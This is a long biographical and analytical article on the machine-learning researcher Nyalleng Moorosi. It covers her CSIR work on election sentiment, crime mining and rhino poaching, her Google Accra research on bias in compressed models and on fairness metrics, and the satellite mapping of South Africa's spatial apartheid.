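# Nyalleng Moorosi: From Lesotho and South Africa to Google Accra and the Distributed AI Research Institute

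## Early life, education and data science at South Africa's CSIR

Nyalleng Moorosi is a computer scientist from Lesotho, a small mountain kingdom surrounded by South Africa. Her field is machine learning, in which programs find patterns in example data and use them to classify or predict new cases. She is a senior researcher at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a nonprofit that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in 2021. According to her DAIR staff page, *Nyalleng Moorosi*, she is interested in building models that centre "populations often regarded as peripheral". Before DAIR she worked for Google and, earlier, for the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), South Africa's state research organisation.

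Only rough dates are available for her moves. She was at the CSIR by early 2016 and still there in March 2018, and *Social media data used to identify crime patterns* (Letsebe, 2018) lists her among the CSIR researchers at a press briefing on 11 June 2018. Later that year she co-hosted *DL Indaba*, an episode of Google's cloud-computing show GCP Podcast, recorded at the Deep Learning Indaba, the annual African machine-learning gathering she helped to found. She said in the episode that she had "recently joined" the Google AI team bound for Accra, Ghana, where the company opened its centre in April 2019. At Google she worked first with Google Brain, a deep-learning research group, and then with the Ethical AI team, according to DS-I Africa (2024), an African data-science consortium that invited her to a meeting. She was still at Google when she gave the Harvard talk *Understanding the Socio-Technical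 Pipeline of AI for Public Enterprises* (2021), and she had moved to DAIR by January 2024.

### Before the CSIR

Little is public about Moorosi's early life. *Nyalleng puts Lesotho on the map*, an article about Google's Accra laboratory in the Lesotho newspaper The Reporter, says only that she comes from Lesotho and holds a bachelor's degree from a liberal arts college, without naming the college or the subject. Her schooling, the year of her degree and any postgraduate study remain undocumented.

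Before joining the CSIR, Moorosi lectured in computer science at the University of Fort Hare, in South Africa's Eastern Cape, and worked as a software engineer at Thomson Reuters, according to her biography for the GCP Podcast. The biography gives no dates for either job, but says she began machine-learning research at the CSIR. A staff profile from her CSIR years, on the website of DSIDE, a student training programme she led, mentions a particular interest in modelling human behaviour and a fascination with both the social and pure sciences.

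Moorosi was a data scientist and senior researcher in the CSIR's Modelling and Digital Science unit, where she had plenty of human behaviour to model. Parliament established the CSIR, which describes its purpose as research and industrial development that improve the quality of life of the country's people, in 1945. It does a huge range of work, much of it for other public bodies. Moorosi's projects included work with a broadcaster, a parks service and a training scheme for students.

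All of these projects ran into the same practical difficulty with training data, the examples from which a machine-learning system learns its patterns. To sort tweets into praise and complaint, for example, people first label a few thousand by hand. The program then works out which words tend to go with each label and uses those tendencies to score unlabelled tweets. If every labelled tweet was in English, the program has no basis for scoring tweets in Sesotho. If every labelled tweet came from Johannesburg, the program may still produce a confident score for a tweet from a village in Limpopo, but there is no particular reason to expect that score to be right.

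### The 2016 election dashboard

The South African Broadcasting Corporation (SABC), the country's public broadcaster, hired the CSIR to help cover the municipal elections of 3 August 2016. A team of twelve under the researcher Peter Schmitz forecast the results from early counts. Moorosi and a colleague, Ofentswe Lebogo, worked separately from the forecasters and analysed social media posts about the election.

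Their system collected tweets and Facebook posts, sorted them by party and topic, and scored their sentiment, an estimate of how positively or negatively the writer felt about the subject. It then charted the totals. According to SABC News' *New tool scrutinises SA political twittersphere* (2016), the system was meant to show the broadcaster's journalists which issues and people dominated the political conversation. Speaking at the results centre in Pretoria, Moorosi said the team had built it from open-source tools and so had spent very little on software. Vukosi Marivate, a colleague on the project, said the public could download a version.

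Moorosi also told SABC News that Twitter gave people a public forum, and that software like hers let politicians and journalists gauge the electorate's mood there. "It is a way of holding one's representative accountable in a virtual sense," she said.

According to a 2018 magazine profile of Moorosi, the system ran for about four days, scored sentiment in all 11 of the country's official languages at the time, and sometimes took in more than a million tweets an hour. There is reason for some doubt about the hourly figure, because the dashboard showed far less activity. At 16:30 on polling day, it showed 636 mentions of #VoteEFF over the previous hour, 120 of #VoteANC and 75 of #IEC, the tag for the electoral commission. These three hashtags were only part of the traffic, and the night of the results may have been much busier, but their total of 831 mentions is less than a thousandth of the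 reported peak.

The same snapshot shows how much hashtag counts can differ from votes. The Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF), a young left-wing party, led the governing African National Congress (ANC) by more than five to one in hashtags. In the final results that the CSIR published, the ANC took 44.9 per cent of the vote in Johannesburg and the EFF 10.9 per cent. In Tshwane, the municipality that includes Pretoria, the figures were 41.5 and 11.6 per cent.

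According to the 2018 profile, the system's data came mostly from the big cities, a serious limit in a country with a large rural electorate. But the hashtag count was also badly wrong for Johannesburg and Tshwane, which are big cities, so geography cannot be the whole explanation. Counting campaign hashtags measures how many people campaign online, and some parties have many more of those people per voter than others.

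Schmitz's forecasters had an easier problem in one respect, because they knew which districts had yet to report, whereas nobody has a list of the voters who never tweet. Early on the morning after the vote, with 5 to 10 per cent of voting districts declared, the ANC had 39.5 per cent of the raw count in Johannesburg. The forecasters' model predicted 44.5 per cent, within half a point of the final result.

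Smaller problems also distorted the results. Marivate warned about fake posts, and two spellings of one hashtag that differed only in capitalisation could end up in separate groups. Language could also skew the results and was probably the hardest problem, because in 2016 English had far more labelled text for scoring sentiment than, say, isiXhosa or Sesotho, and South Africans often mix languages within a single post. Accuracy figures for the separate languages do not seem to be public, so it is difficult to know whether the scoring worked equally well in all 11 languages or well in only one.

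Journalists can still learn a lot from the dashboard about what people are arguing about at a given hour, provided that nobody mistakes it for a poll. The CSIR evidently thought the approach was worth repeating, since it took part in another monitoring project for the 2021 municipal elections. DSFSI, a research group with Marivate as its contact, introduced that project with a warning about the spread of false information online.

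### Mining social media for crime reports

In 2015/16, before their election work, Moorosi and Marivate led four students in building a system that searched public Twitter and Facebook posts for reports of crime. DSIDE's *Project Siphon* explains that they built it because many South African crimes go unreported and the public received official statistics only once a year. By 2018 Marivate was describing police figures as quarterly but still too coarse for research.

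Siphon worked in four steps:

1. It pulled in posts that contained words related to crime, mostly from community forums for law enforcement and from users who often wrote about crime.
2. It cleaned the text. A dictionary turned irregular spellings into standard words, and the program stripped out web links, abbreviations and special characters.
3. It looked for an address in the text and used OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain, to convert the address into coordinates.
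4. It plotted the results as a map of incidents, a heat map, and daily and weekly charts.

The students used Hadoop, software that splits a job among many computers, because there was so much text. They left the more difficult tasks for future work, including machine learning for the language processing and a way to verify that an incident had really happened. Without verification, Siphon mapped reports of crime rather than confirmed crimes, so several people's posts about the same hijacking might look like several hijackings. A post without an address had no obvious place on the map.

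The map also depended on who was posting. DSIDE put active social media accounts at about 22 per cent of the population and presented this as an opportunity, since it made South Africa unusually active online for a developing country. But nearly four in five people had no active account. A burglary in a poor settlement could reach the map only if someone with a phone and data chose to post about it.

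This matters because the intended users were the police. Officers who patrol where the map is brightest will favour neighbourhoods that post a lot. A system that learns from old police records can seem to justify watching the same districts closely again, because close watching in the past led to more recorded crime there. Marivate, then acting head of the data science group, raised both concerns at the June 2018 briefing. Letsebe reported him as saying that social media might represent "only a subset of the population" or "perpetuate discrimination given past data". He thought the technique was no good against individual crimes but could reveal patterns that made policing more effective.

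By then the work had moved beyond a student prototype. The group had run a pilot with Pulego Communications, a small technology firm, and had built the analytics for a safety app in Tshwane. Residents filed reports directly through the app, which avoided one of Siphon's problems because they knew they were making a report.

People who post on Twitter don't know this, which is the main privacy objection. A woman who warns her neighbours about a break-in has not obviously agreed to have her post used in a police system that can also read her other posts. Such tools had already gone wrong in American cities. Data-Smart City Solutions, a Harvard site on urban government, describes the backlash against police departments in Baltimore, Chicago and Fresno that worked with firms such as Geofeedia. One of Geofeedia's stated goals was to get around the privacy options on sites like Facebook, and its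 platform used fake profiles to track people's locations.

In South Africa, the worry extended to the intelligence services. Swart reported in *Social Media*, a piece for the news site Daily Maverick, that they outsourced social media analysis to private companies, and that public posts could reveal a good deal about a person's thoughts and movements. The constitution guarantees a right to privacy, and the Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013 is the main law on personal data, according to Privacy International's *State of Privacy South Africa* (2019). But most of the act's duties took effect only in July 2020, years after Siphon.

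Moorosi took up privacy early, as first author of a five-page conference paper with Marivate, *Privacy in mining crime data from social Media* (2015), which examines the subject from a South African perspective. Her DSIDE staff profile also lists "privacy preserving data mining" alongside predictive policing among her current work. Such techniques allow researchers to learn about a group without exposing its members, for example by removing names, publishing only totals for an area, or adding small random errors to the figures. Her work in both areas suggests that she saw privacy as a condition on this kind of work rather than a reason to give it up. These techniques answer only part of the objection to such work. A map of monthly totals by suburb exposes nobody in particular, but it doesn't help a suburb whose residents rarely post or one that gets too many patrols.

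### Rhino poaching in Kruger National Park

From 2016 until 2018 Moorosi worked with park rangers on a project to forecast poaching and understand it well enough to help prevent it. South African National Parks and the CSIR had announced a five-year technology partnership in September 2013, with Kruger National Park as its first focus, according to TechCentral's *Technology to help fight rhino poaching* (2013). An interview with Moorosi, TWIML AI's *Data Science for Poaching Prevention and Disease Treatment with Nyalleng Moorosi* (2018), classifies the project as predictive policing, and its summary mentions problems with data collection, the pipelines that carry data from the field to the model, and sparse data.

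Poaching attacks are sparse relative to the area and time a prediction program has to cover. Kruger covers nearly 20,000 square kilometres. Dividing it into one-kilometre squares gives some seven million combinations of square and night in a year, and even several hundred attacks would fill a tiny fraction of them. A program that predicted "no poaching" everywhere, every night, would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time but would not help a ranger decide where to go that evening.

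The records were also incomplete. Koen, de Villiers and colleagues, writing mainly from another part of the CSIR, describe this as the central difficulty of modelling rhino poaching. There are many attacks, but they may be scattered across a vast area, and the data on them have gaps. Rangers presumably find more carcasses where they patrol more, so, as in city policing, an area with no recorded incidents may be safe or just unvisited.

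The CSIR thesis *Predictive Policing in an Endangered Species Context* (2017) addressed the shortage of data for Kruger by building knowledge about causes into a Bayesian network, a diagram that links causes to effects and attaches probabilities to the links. Experts can supply estimates where records are lacking. The thesis was the first to apply the method to wildlife crime. It is unclear whether Moorosi's project used the same approach or whether rangers ever acted on its predictions.

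Moorosi later used the rhino project as the case study for a talk at Harvard. In the abstract, she recalled that by 2016 many governments had embraced the promise of "AI for Social Good", as had the CSIR, and she promised to discuss losses as well as wins. She described an environment in which budgets, deadlines, scope and even the desired outcomes kept changing, so a team needed social tools as much as technical ones. Such changes plausibly explain why a public project might struggle even with a good model. A forecast takes years of steady data collection to build and test, and a client whose priorities change every budget cycle may not wait for it.

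### Proteins and pancreatic cancer

In 2017 Moorosi joined a medical study, but descriptions of it conflict. According to TWIML AI's summary, she investigated a drug treatment that "was causing pancreatic cancer in South Africans". According to the 2018 magazine profile, the study examined proteins in pancreatic cancer, using samples from Black patients. The profile is much more likely to be right, because her GCP Podcast biography from later that year mentions "searching for Biomarkers in African cancer proteomes", which fits a protein study. TWIML AI's summary probably garbled an interview that touched on both treatment and disease.

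A proteome is the full set of proteins in a cell or tissue, and a biomarker is a measurable sign of disease, such as a protein that is unusually abundant in people with a tumour. Pancreatic cancer is a good candidate for biomarker research because it tends to cause few symptoms until it is advanced. Researchers measure thousands of proteins in samples from patients, compare them with healthy tissue and look for consistent differences.

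The researchers chose Black patients because most published genetic and molecular research draws on people of European descent. A marker that works well for Europeans may work less well in a population with different genetic variants, diets or other illnesses, and researchers can't tell without testing samples from that population. In a country where the great majority of people are Black, a test checked only on Europeans would have an unknown error rate for most patients.

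Sparse data was a danger here too, in a different form, because a study like this measures a great many proteins in rather few patients. If a researcher compares 5,000 proteins and accepts any difference that chance alone would produce one time in twenty, about 250 will look significant even if none is connected with the disease. Researchers can reduce this risk by setting stricter thresholds and testing the candidates on a second group of patients. No biomarker from Moorosi's part of the study has been documented.

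### Training students: DSIDE

Moorosi was also program and technical lead of DSIDE (Data Science for Impact and Decision Enhancement), the CSIR scheme in which the Siphon students had worked. The national Department of Science and Technology paid attention to it as a source of scarce skills. Students from many disciplines spent 12 weeks working on a real problem with a mentor. A master's student in epidemiology, for example, wrote the Siphon team's account of its project. Besides mentoring on Siphon, Moorosi led Khulo, a project that tracked careers and modelled the job market.

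*Data science promises better decision-making for South Africa*, a government release carried by Science|Business in February 2019, after she had left, reports that 150 of the 212 students in the first four years had found jobs, at employers such as the Reserve Bank and the revenue service. That is 71 per cent, which looks good, although students who can win a place on such a programme might have done well without it. Past projects included a system to detect rock falls in mines and a scheduling system for a hospital in New Zealand.

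That year's students repeatedly ran into the same problem as their teachers. One team tried to predict protests over poor public services and found that some of its records were duplicated and others were missing. Its data also showed 75 per cent of people approving of clinics in the Eastern Cape. Modelling would not have exposed this figure as suspect, but Zinzi Villo, a team member from the province, knew the clinics and did not believe it.

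In Moorosi's last years at the CSIR, she co-wrote *A Critical and Systemic Consideration of Data for Sustainable Development in Africa* (Moorosi, Thinyane and Marivate, 2017), which challenged the claim that a "data revolution" would transform poor countries. The paper set this claim against those countries' structural problems and concluded that data could help African development only in combination with other conditions. The following year, *Exploring data science for public good in South Africa* (Marivate and Moorosi, 2018) applied the idea to the CSIR's clients and examined how ready the government was in its data policies, supply of skilled people and ethics. A workshop talk under the same title, which drew on four years of the work, was blunter about the state's role, saying that some official policies and investments had helped and others had "created difficulties and challenges".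 In 2018 Moorosi also hired Raesetje Sefala, a young researcher with whom she would study the legacy of apartheid planning from satellite images.

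## Research at Google's AI centre in Accra

Moorosi joined Google in 2018, while the company was setting up its first AI research centre in Africa. Google had announced the centre on 13 June that year in a post titled *Google AI in Ghana*. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, wrote it with Moustapha Cisse, a Senegalese research scientist who had recently come from Facebook. They cited growing interest in machine learning across the continent and argued that the world should be well represented in the development of AI.

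The centre opened in April 2019, a few months late. Cisse led a team of nine others, according to CNN's *Google has opened its first Africa Artificial Intelligence center in Ghana*. In Techpoint Africa's *How Google is driving artificial intelligence for Africa by Africans*, a company representative said Google had no strong reason for choosing Ghana beyond spreading its initiatives evenly across Africa.

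The team's remit was broad for ten people. When the lab was announced, a spokesperson told VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* that it would work on medical diagnosis and treatment, fairness, and ways of understanding what machine-learning models do. Adepoju (2019) reported in *Google opens AI centre in Accra* that by the opening, Cisse was also talking about crop disease, education and satellite images that could inform policy. He also promised research grants, PhD scholarships and better machine translation for African languages. Reporters often illustrated these plans with an app that diagnoses diseased cassava plants from a phone photo, but the centre had not made it. Cisse told CNN that a university in Pennsylvania and the International Institute of Tropical Agriculture had built the app with TensorFlow, Google's free machine-learning software.

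The centre's most substantial output since then is probably Open Buildings, a free dataset of building outlines that the Africa team launched in 2021. A program outlines likely buildings in satellite images and gives each outline a confidence score. The third version contains 1.8 billion detections across 58 million square kilometres of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Architect Africa's *Open Buildings in Practice* still gave those figures in January 2026. According to Google's *How we used AI to build our newest Open Buildings dataset*, governments and the United Nations have used it to estimate where people live and to plan vaccination campaigns. The dataset records only a building's shape and position, so planners need other sources to identify which buildings are clinics.

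Moorosi was a research software engineer and one of the centre's first employees, according to DAIR. A speaker biography for AMLD, a machine-learning conference in Lausanne, described her work in Accra in 2020 as projects on inclusion and fairness and on using satellite images to understand African cities. The satellite work sounds similar to Open Buildings, but the computer science bibliography dblp lists no paper on that project under her name. Her published satellite work from these years is a dataset on South African neighbourhoods. Her move from Google Brain to the Ethical AI team is undated, but by February 2020 she was publishing with that team's two leaders, Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru.

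### The case for representative data

Moorosi made much the same argument to several reporters who toured the centre in 2019. She told Techpoint Africa that an algorithm depends on its data, so more diverse data makes it more accurate for the people it is meant to serve. She told CNN that developers build "for the world you know and your neighborhood" and forget that a successful product may end up in other people's neighbourhoods. Google's own Photos app labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas soon after its launch in 2015. Moorosi wanted more Africans in the data and "diverse teams working on these algorithms".

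Google was far from having such teams. *Artificial intelligence can sort out most of Africa's problems*, an account of a tour of the centre published by the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, cited figures from the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York. Women made up 10 per cent of Google's AI research staff, and Black employees 2.5 per cent of its whole workforce. In remarks that Ashesi University (2019) published, Cisse called for researchers from everywhere and for research "done everywhere".

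The part of Moorosi's argument about data is right. Blond men make up only 0.85 per cent of the training data in CelebA, a widely used collection of celebrity photographs, while blonde women make up 14 per cent. A program that learned to recognise blond hair but got every blond man wrong would lose less than one percentage point of accuracy, so training that rewards overall accuracy does little to correct such errors. When Moorosi and four Google colleagues trained a program to recognise blond hair in these photographs, it missed 63 per cent of the blond men and 19 per cent of the blonde women. More pictures of blond men would very likely have narrowed that gap.

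Moorosi described her Kruger work to The Standard as an example of AI already in use in Africa. The team combined the park's past records with weather, geography and animal behaviour to make a grid of where poachers were likely to be, and the grid changed each day as new data came in. Sparse records were still a problem, even though this was an African project using African data.

### Bias in compressed models

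The blond-hair program came from a study of compressed learning systems, which mattered a good deal in Accra because many Africans had cheap phones with very little memory. Feature phones, which do much less than smartphones, accounted for 60 per cent of the phones sold on the continent in 2017. Cisse told The Standard that the centre wanted learning systems "as accurate and as compact as possible" so that they would run on such devices. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Sara Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues examined who is harmed when engineers shrink a system. Hooker and Moorosi contributed equally to the paper.

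A neural network stores what it has learned in a large set of numbers called weights. Engineers can shrink the network by pruning, which deletes the weights that matter least, or by quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. The researchers did both. For pruning, they trained 30 networks at each of six levels, deleting between 30 and 99 per cent of the weights, to distinguish the effect of compression from random variation between training runs.

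Overall accuracy hardly moved. It was 94.7 per cent for the full networks and 93.4 per cent after the researchers had deleted 95 per cent of the weights. The errors behind those averages changed rather more:

| Group | Non-blond people labelled blond, full → pruned | Blond people missed, full → pruned | All errors, full → pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.73% → 3.08% | 22.03% → 29.57% | 5.30% → 6.61% |
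| Men | 0.93% → 1.39% | 62.65% → 67.92% | 2.37% → 2.95% |
| Women | 4.12% → 4.39% | 19.09% → 26.78% | 7.15% → 8.92% |
| Younger people | 2.59% → 2.67% | 21.35% → 28.57% | 5.17% → 6.23% |
| Older people | 3.18% → 4.32% | 24.47% → 33.13% | 5.73% → 7.78% |

Hooker and colleagues concluded that compression amplifies bias because it preserves the network's average accuracy by reducing its accuracy on rare cases. They emphasised the first kind of error, which rose by half among men, doubled among older men, and rose by only 6 per cent among women.

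The evidence on sex is weaker than this suggests. Total errors rose by about a quarter for both men and women, and the share of blond people the network missed rose faster among women. The age gap is more convincing, since total errors rose by 36 per cent among older people and 21 per cent among younger ones. The paper's separate figures for younger and older women repeat those for both sexes together, apparently through a copying error, so readers cannot check whether the age gap holds among women.

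The paper also offers a way to find the damage without knowing anyone's age or sex, which may be its more useful contribution. An auditor compares the majority verdict of the full networks on each photo with that of the pruned ones, and keeps the photos on which they disagree. After removing 90 per cent of the weights, the researchers found 3,229 such photos, few enough for a person to look through. Accuracy on them was about 50 per cent, no better than chance, and attributes that were rare in the training data were unusually common among them. The method fails on training photos if the networks label all of them correctly, because then they never disagree.

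All of the networks learned from the same photographs, so the extra errors came from engineering. Better engineering can apparently prevent many of them. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), which extended this research, found that engineers who prune and retrain networks in the right way can remove up to 90 per cent of the weights without adding bias, although bias does emerge when they remove more. Moorosi's advice to reporters about data is therefore incomplete, because somebody also has to test the small version that goes on the phone.

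### Choosing what counts as fair

*Diversity and Inclusion Metrics in Subset Selection* (Mitchell, Baker and colleagues, 2020), on which Moorosi was third author, proposed ways to score a small selection from a larger pool, such as the first page of an image search. The paper distinguished diversity from inclusion, which people often confuse. A selection is diverse if its mix of people, by gender or race for instance, comes close to a chosen target, and inclusive if the person searching finds herself well represented in it.

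Their worked example concerns a 70-year-old woman with very dark skin who wants two pictures of scientists. The system has three to choose from, all of women, and scores each for how closely it matches her:

- The first scientist is 31 and has nearly the same skin tone, which gives scores of 0.83 for skin and 0.61 for age.
- The second is 23 and somewhat lighter, with scores of 0.67 and 0.53.
- The third is 47 and lighter still, with scores of 0.50 and 0.77.

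If the system picks the pair with the best average score, it shows her the first and third pictures. If it picks the pair whose worst score is least bad, it shows her the first and second. Both rules have a respected basis in philosophy, the first in utilitarianism and the second in egalitarianism, and adding more photographs won't resolve which one to use.

The researchers then tested their definitions on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. They collected 491 valid responses comparing sets of stock photos of doctors, janitors and six other occupations. Sets designed to be both diverse and inclusive scored highest on both measures, and sets designed to be neither scored lowest. But respondents rated the sets designed to be diverse without being inclusive as more inclusive than diverse, contrary to the theory. Men did this more than women. People evidently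 see some difference between diversity and inclusion, though perhaps not exactly the one the formulas define.

One way to choose a rule is to ask the people it affects. Moorosi also co-wrote *Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical* (Peng, Naecker and colleagues, 2020), which describes a planned experiment to do this with online workers like those who label training data. A thousand people would transcribe handwriting for up to an hour and then vote on how to share out bonuses. The vote would determine real pay for half of them and be hypothetical for the rest, so the researchers could measure the difference between what people call fair and what they choose when money depends on it. The paper contains no results.

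It does include a proof that an employer sometimes has to choose between two guarantees. Suppose an employer pays by measured output, output is an imperfect measure of work, and groups differ in their work or pay. Then the employer can't guarantee both that people who do the same work get the same pay whatever their group, and that people who get the same pay have done the same work whatever their group.

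### Health data and the choice of task

Moorosi also co-wrote *Healthsheet* with nine others (Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues, 2022). *Healthsheet* adapts for medical data an earlier proposal by Gebru and others for datasheets, which are questionnaires in which the makers of a dataset explain why they collected it, from whom and how. The team interviewed 21 experts and tested the medical version on three public datasets, one of hospital records and two on multiple sclerosis.

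There is a lot to disclose about medical data. The usual scale for disability in multiple sclerosis, for example, goes back to men whom the US Army hospitalised during the Second World War. One interviewee thought that data from American hospitals might be usable in a South African hospital but probably not in an Eritrean one. All the interviewees said they would use a Healthsheet if a dataset came with one, but getting people to write them is harder. The original datasheet proposal had 574 citations by then, but very few of the researchers who cited it had produced a datasheet. Interviewees explained that the work earns little credit, and one added that the maker of an odd dataset might prefer to hide its oddities.

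The interviews also tested Moorosi's hope for diverse teams. Sickle cell disease and cystic fibrosis are genetic disorders of similar severity, but cystic fibrosis, which mainly affects white people, gets far more research money than sickle cell disease, which mainly affects Black people. The draft questionnaire included a question about the make-up of the research team. One interviewee objected that the team's make-up might explain why somebody had made a cystic fibrosis dataset but would not change what was in it. Most of the others wanted to keep the question, and a version of it survived. A more diverse team may notice what is missing from the data, but a funder has often chosen the disease before the team meets.

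Ownership is a further problem, which better data does not solve. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, the cognitive scientist Birhane (2020) objected to Western technology monopolies that control digital systems in Africa and present this as a way to help the poor. She called it "the same colonial tale" in technological form. A system that recognised every African face perfectly would not resolve her objection, and collecting the faces would give a foreign company more personal data. In his interview with CNN, Cisse responded to the privacy worry by saying that Google's algorithms had to be fair, transparent and respectful of users' privacy. He also stressed that the company published most of its research and code. Open Buildings is free for anyone to use, but Google still decides what to map next. Moorosi later wrote for DAIR about who should profit from technology built on Indigenous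 languages.

### The Ethical AI dispute

The Ethical AI team lost both its leaders within three months. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper she had co-written on the risks of large language models. Dean told staff the paper ignored too much relevant research to meet Google's standard for publication, and that the company had accepted Gebru's resignation after she set conditions for staying. Gebru said Google had fired her. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, accusing her of taking confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and to speak up about Gebru's firing.

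Moorosi had written with both women but did not leave Google at once. *Healthsheet*, from February 2022, still lists her under "Google Research, Lesotho". She does not appear to have said publicly why she left.

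## Mapping the legacy of apartheid from satellite images

In all three of her research jobs, Moorosi has worked on a project to map South Africa's rich and poor neighbourhoods from satellite images. Raesetje Sefala, whom Moorosi hired at the CSIR in 2018, leads the research. Sefala grew up in a township, one of the neighbourhoods to which apartheid law confined Black, Coloured (mixed-ancestry) or Indian residents, usually on a city's outskirts. Parliament repealed the apartheid laws in 1991, but neighbourhoods are still separated by race and wealth, a pattern researchers call spatial apartheid.

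Sefala told Mozilla (2022) that hospitals and schools in her township were overcrowded, unlike those in the suburbs, and that she had always wondered why. She took up the question for her master's degree at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. She wanted to know whether public resources were still distributed as they had been under apartheid, but could find no data that mapped townships over time.

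Moorosi recalled in MIT Technology Review's *How satellite images and AI could help fight spatial apartheid* (2024) that Sefala "was absolutely brilliant and fully understood the concept of machine learning". According to the article, Moorosi made Sefala realise that she was not alone in worrying about segregation. Moorosi, then at Google Research, co-authored the main paper, *Constructing a Visual Dataset to Study the Effects of Spatial Apartheid* (Sefala, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. By January 2024 she was co-advising Sefala at DAIR.

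Sefala seems to have built most of the dataset, models and software. Her CV, *Raesetje Sefala CV 2021*, lists all three among her tasks as a DAIR research fellow from August 2021, and names Timnit Gebru as principal investigator. The other authors were Luzango Mfupe of the CSIR and Richard Klein of the University of the Witwatersrand. Moorosi's contribution to the design or the labelling is undocumented. The funding came from institutions Moorosi knew well. The CSIR and the science department paid for Sefala's scholarship, Google gave a research award and computing credits, and DAIR also contributed. The project also had a graphics card from Nvidia, the prize for the best poster at the 2018 Deep Learning Indaba.

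### One label for townships and suburbs

Statistics South Africa, which runs the census, divides the country into enumeration areas of 100 to 250 households and assigns each to one of 11 land uses, such as farms or industry. It puts both townships and wealthy suburbs under "formal residential". Mozilla's *AI from Above* (2022), a podcast episode about the project, gives the example of Tembisa and the adjacent Kempton Park, which are both in this category. Tembisa is a township of more than half a million people with tightly packed streets and little green space, while Kempton Park has large houses, leafy streets and golf courses.

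The government uses the census to allocate public spending, but nobody can use the census's land-use labels to pick out townships as a group and follow them from year to year. That makes it hard to check whether the places that the apartheid state underfunded still get less money. MIT Technology Review wrote that the shared label in effect hides townships from planners, which is a little strong, because planners can still find poor areas using the census's income data.

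### Labelling a whole country

Labelling satellite images by hand is expensive. A conservation group in the United States spent ten months and $1.3 million on a land map of the Chesapeake Bay watershed, an area about a seventh the size of South Africa. Sefala and her colleagues had a far smaller budget, so they spent two years combining existing maps from public bodies.

The South African National Space Agency supplied 6,768 images, which cover the country in every year from 2006 to 2017. The team labelled only the 550 from 2011, because the land-use map was available only for that year. The paper gives the images' resolution as 10 metres per pixel in one place and 2.5 metres in a caption. The second figure fits South Africa's area much better, because at 10 metres per pixel the 550 images would cover about 21 times that area.

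The researchers then had to separate the townships from the suburbs. They listed the 1,655 "main places" (a larger census unit) that Statistics South Africa had labelled formal residential, and recruited ten graduate students who between them had grown up in all nine provinces. Every student went through the whole list and marked the places they believed were townships, noting how certain they were, often after asking relatives or people who lived there. The researchers classed a place as a township if at least three students marked it, or if one student did and Wikipedia and other sources also listed it as a township.

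This was cheap and sensible, though it probably worked less well for obscure places. KwaZulu-Natal had two students and every other province had one, so a little-known township in Limpopo that was missing from Wikipedia needed votes from at least two people who had grown up elsewhere. The researchers thought their most likely error was mistaking a township for a suburb, partly because students and their relatives had to remember what a neighbourhood had been like in 2011.

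### How a useless model helped

The team trained a U-Net, a neural network that assigns a class to every pixel of an image, and examined its errors to find faults in the labels. They used 19 of the 550 images, cut into small tiles. Their first labels came from the land-use map alone, with townships now a separate class, and had 12 classes including background.

The model labelled 61 per cent of pixels correctly. That sounds respectable for 12 classes, but farmland made up 57 per cent of the training pixels. As with poaching in Kruger, accuracy alone was a poor guide, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures how far a model does better than chance:

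κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of pixels on which the model's predictions match the labels. Chance agreement is the share expected to match if those predictions were shuffled at random among the pixels. Kappa is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

The first model's kappa was 0.0151. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement as (0.61 − 0.0151) / (1 − 0.0151), or about 0.604. The model matched 61 per cent of the labels, only slightly more than the 60.4 per cent that guessing would have matched.

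The model in Sefala's dissertation, *Using satellite images and computer vision* (2020), had an accuracy of 57.45 per cent, lower than the 61 per cent model, but its kappa was 0.4326. Chance agreement was about 0.25, so Sefala's model had learned far more than the 61 per cent model.

The failure came from the land-use map, which records what the government has designated land for, whether or not anyone has built there. An empty field set aside for factories counts as industrial but looks like any other empty field from above, so the team needed to know where the buildings were.

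Eskom, the state electricity company, had mapped the buildings with the CSIR, and its 2011 file contained 12,515,847 points, one for each building. The mappers worked entirely from satellite images. Earlier checks of the method found that the rate of false buildings reached 1.20 per cent in an urban sample but 17.39 per cent in a rural one, so the map is likely to be least reliable in the countryside.

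The researchers expanded each point into a circle with a radius of 0.0007 of a degree, roughly 70 metres. They chose this distance by trial and error, aiming to cover an average suburban house and its yard. They gave each circle the land use of the ground beneath it, merged overlapping circles of the same type and labelled everything else as background. Circles in a dense township merge into one block, but an isolated farmhouse gets a full circle, so the map exaggerates the area that scattered buildings take up. According to Mozilla, Sefala used these data to find that more than 2 million of the country's buildings were in townships.

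With the buildings added, the model did much better. Most of its remaining mistakes were between classes that look alike, such as farmhouses and smallholdings, which a person probably couldn't tell apart from above either. The team therefore merged the 12 classes into four: wealthy, non-wealthy, non-residential and background. Applying the same rearranged formula to the published scores gives the chance agreement at each stage:

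| Labels | Accuracy | Kappa | Chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land use only, 12 classes | 61% | 0.0151 | 0.604 |
| Land use and buildings, 12 classes | 92.94% | 0.6299 | 0.809 |
| Land use and buildings, 4 classes | 96.14% | 0.7578 | 0.841 |

The improvement is real, but kappa is the better measure of its size, because by the last stage so much of each image was background that guessing would have matched 84 per cent of the labels.

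### How good the final map is

In the paper's most convincing test, Sefala and colleagues trained the model on eight provinces and tested it on the ninth, repeating this until each province had been left out once. Accuracy was between 81 and 86 per cent and kappa between 0.75 and 0.81, which are good results for provinces left out of training. Chance agreement works out at about 0.25 for every province, as expected with four equally weighted classes, so empty land no longer inflated the score. The model was weakest on non-residential buildings. In Gauteng, the province that contains Johannesburg and Pretoria, it classified only 58 per cent of them correctly and often misclassified the rest as wealthy neighbourhoods or empty land.

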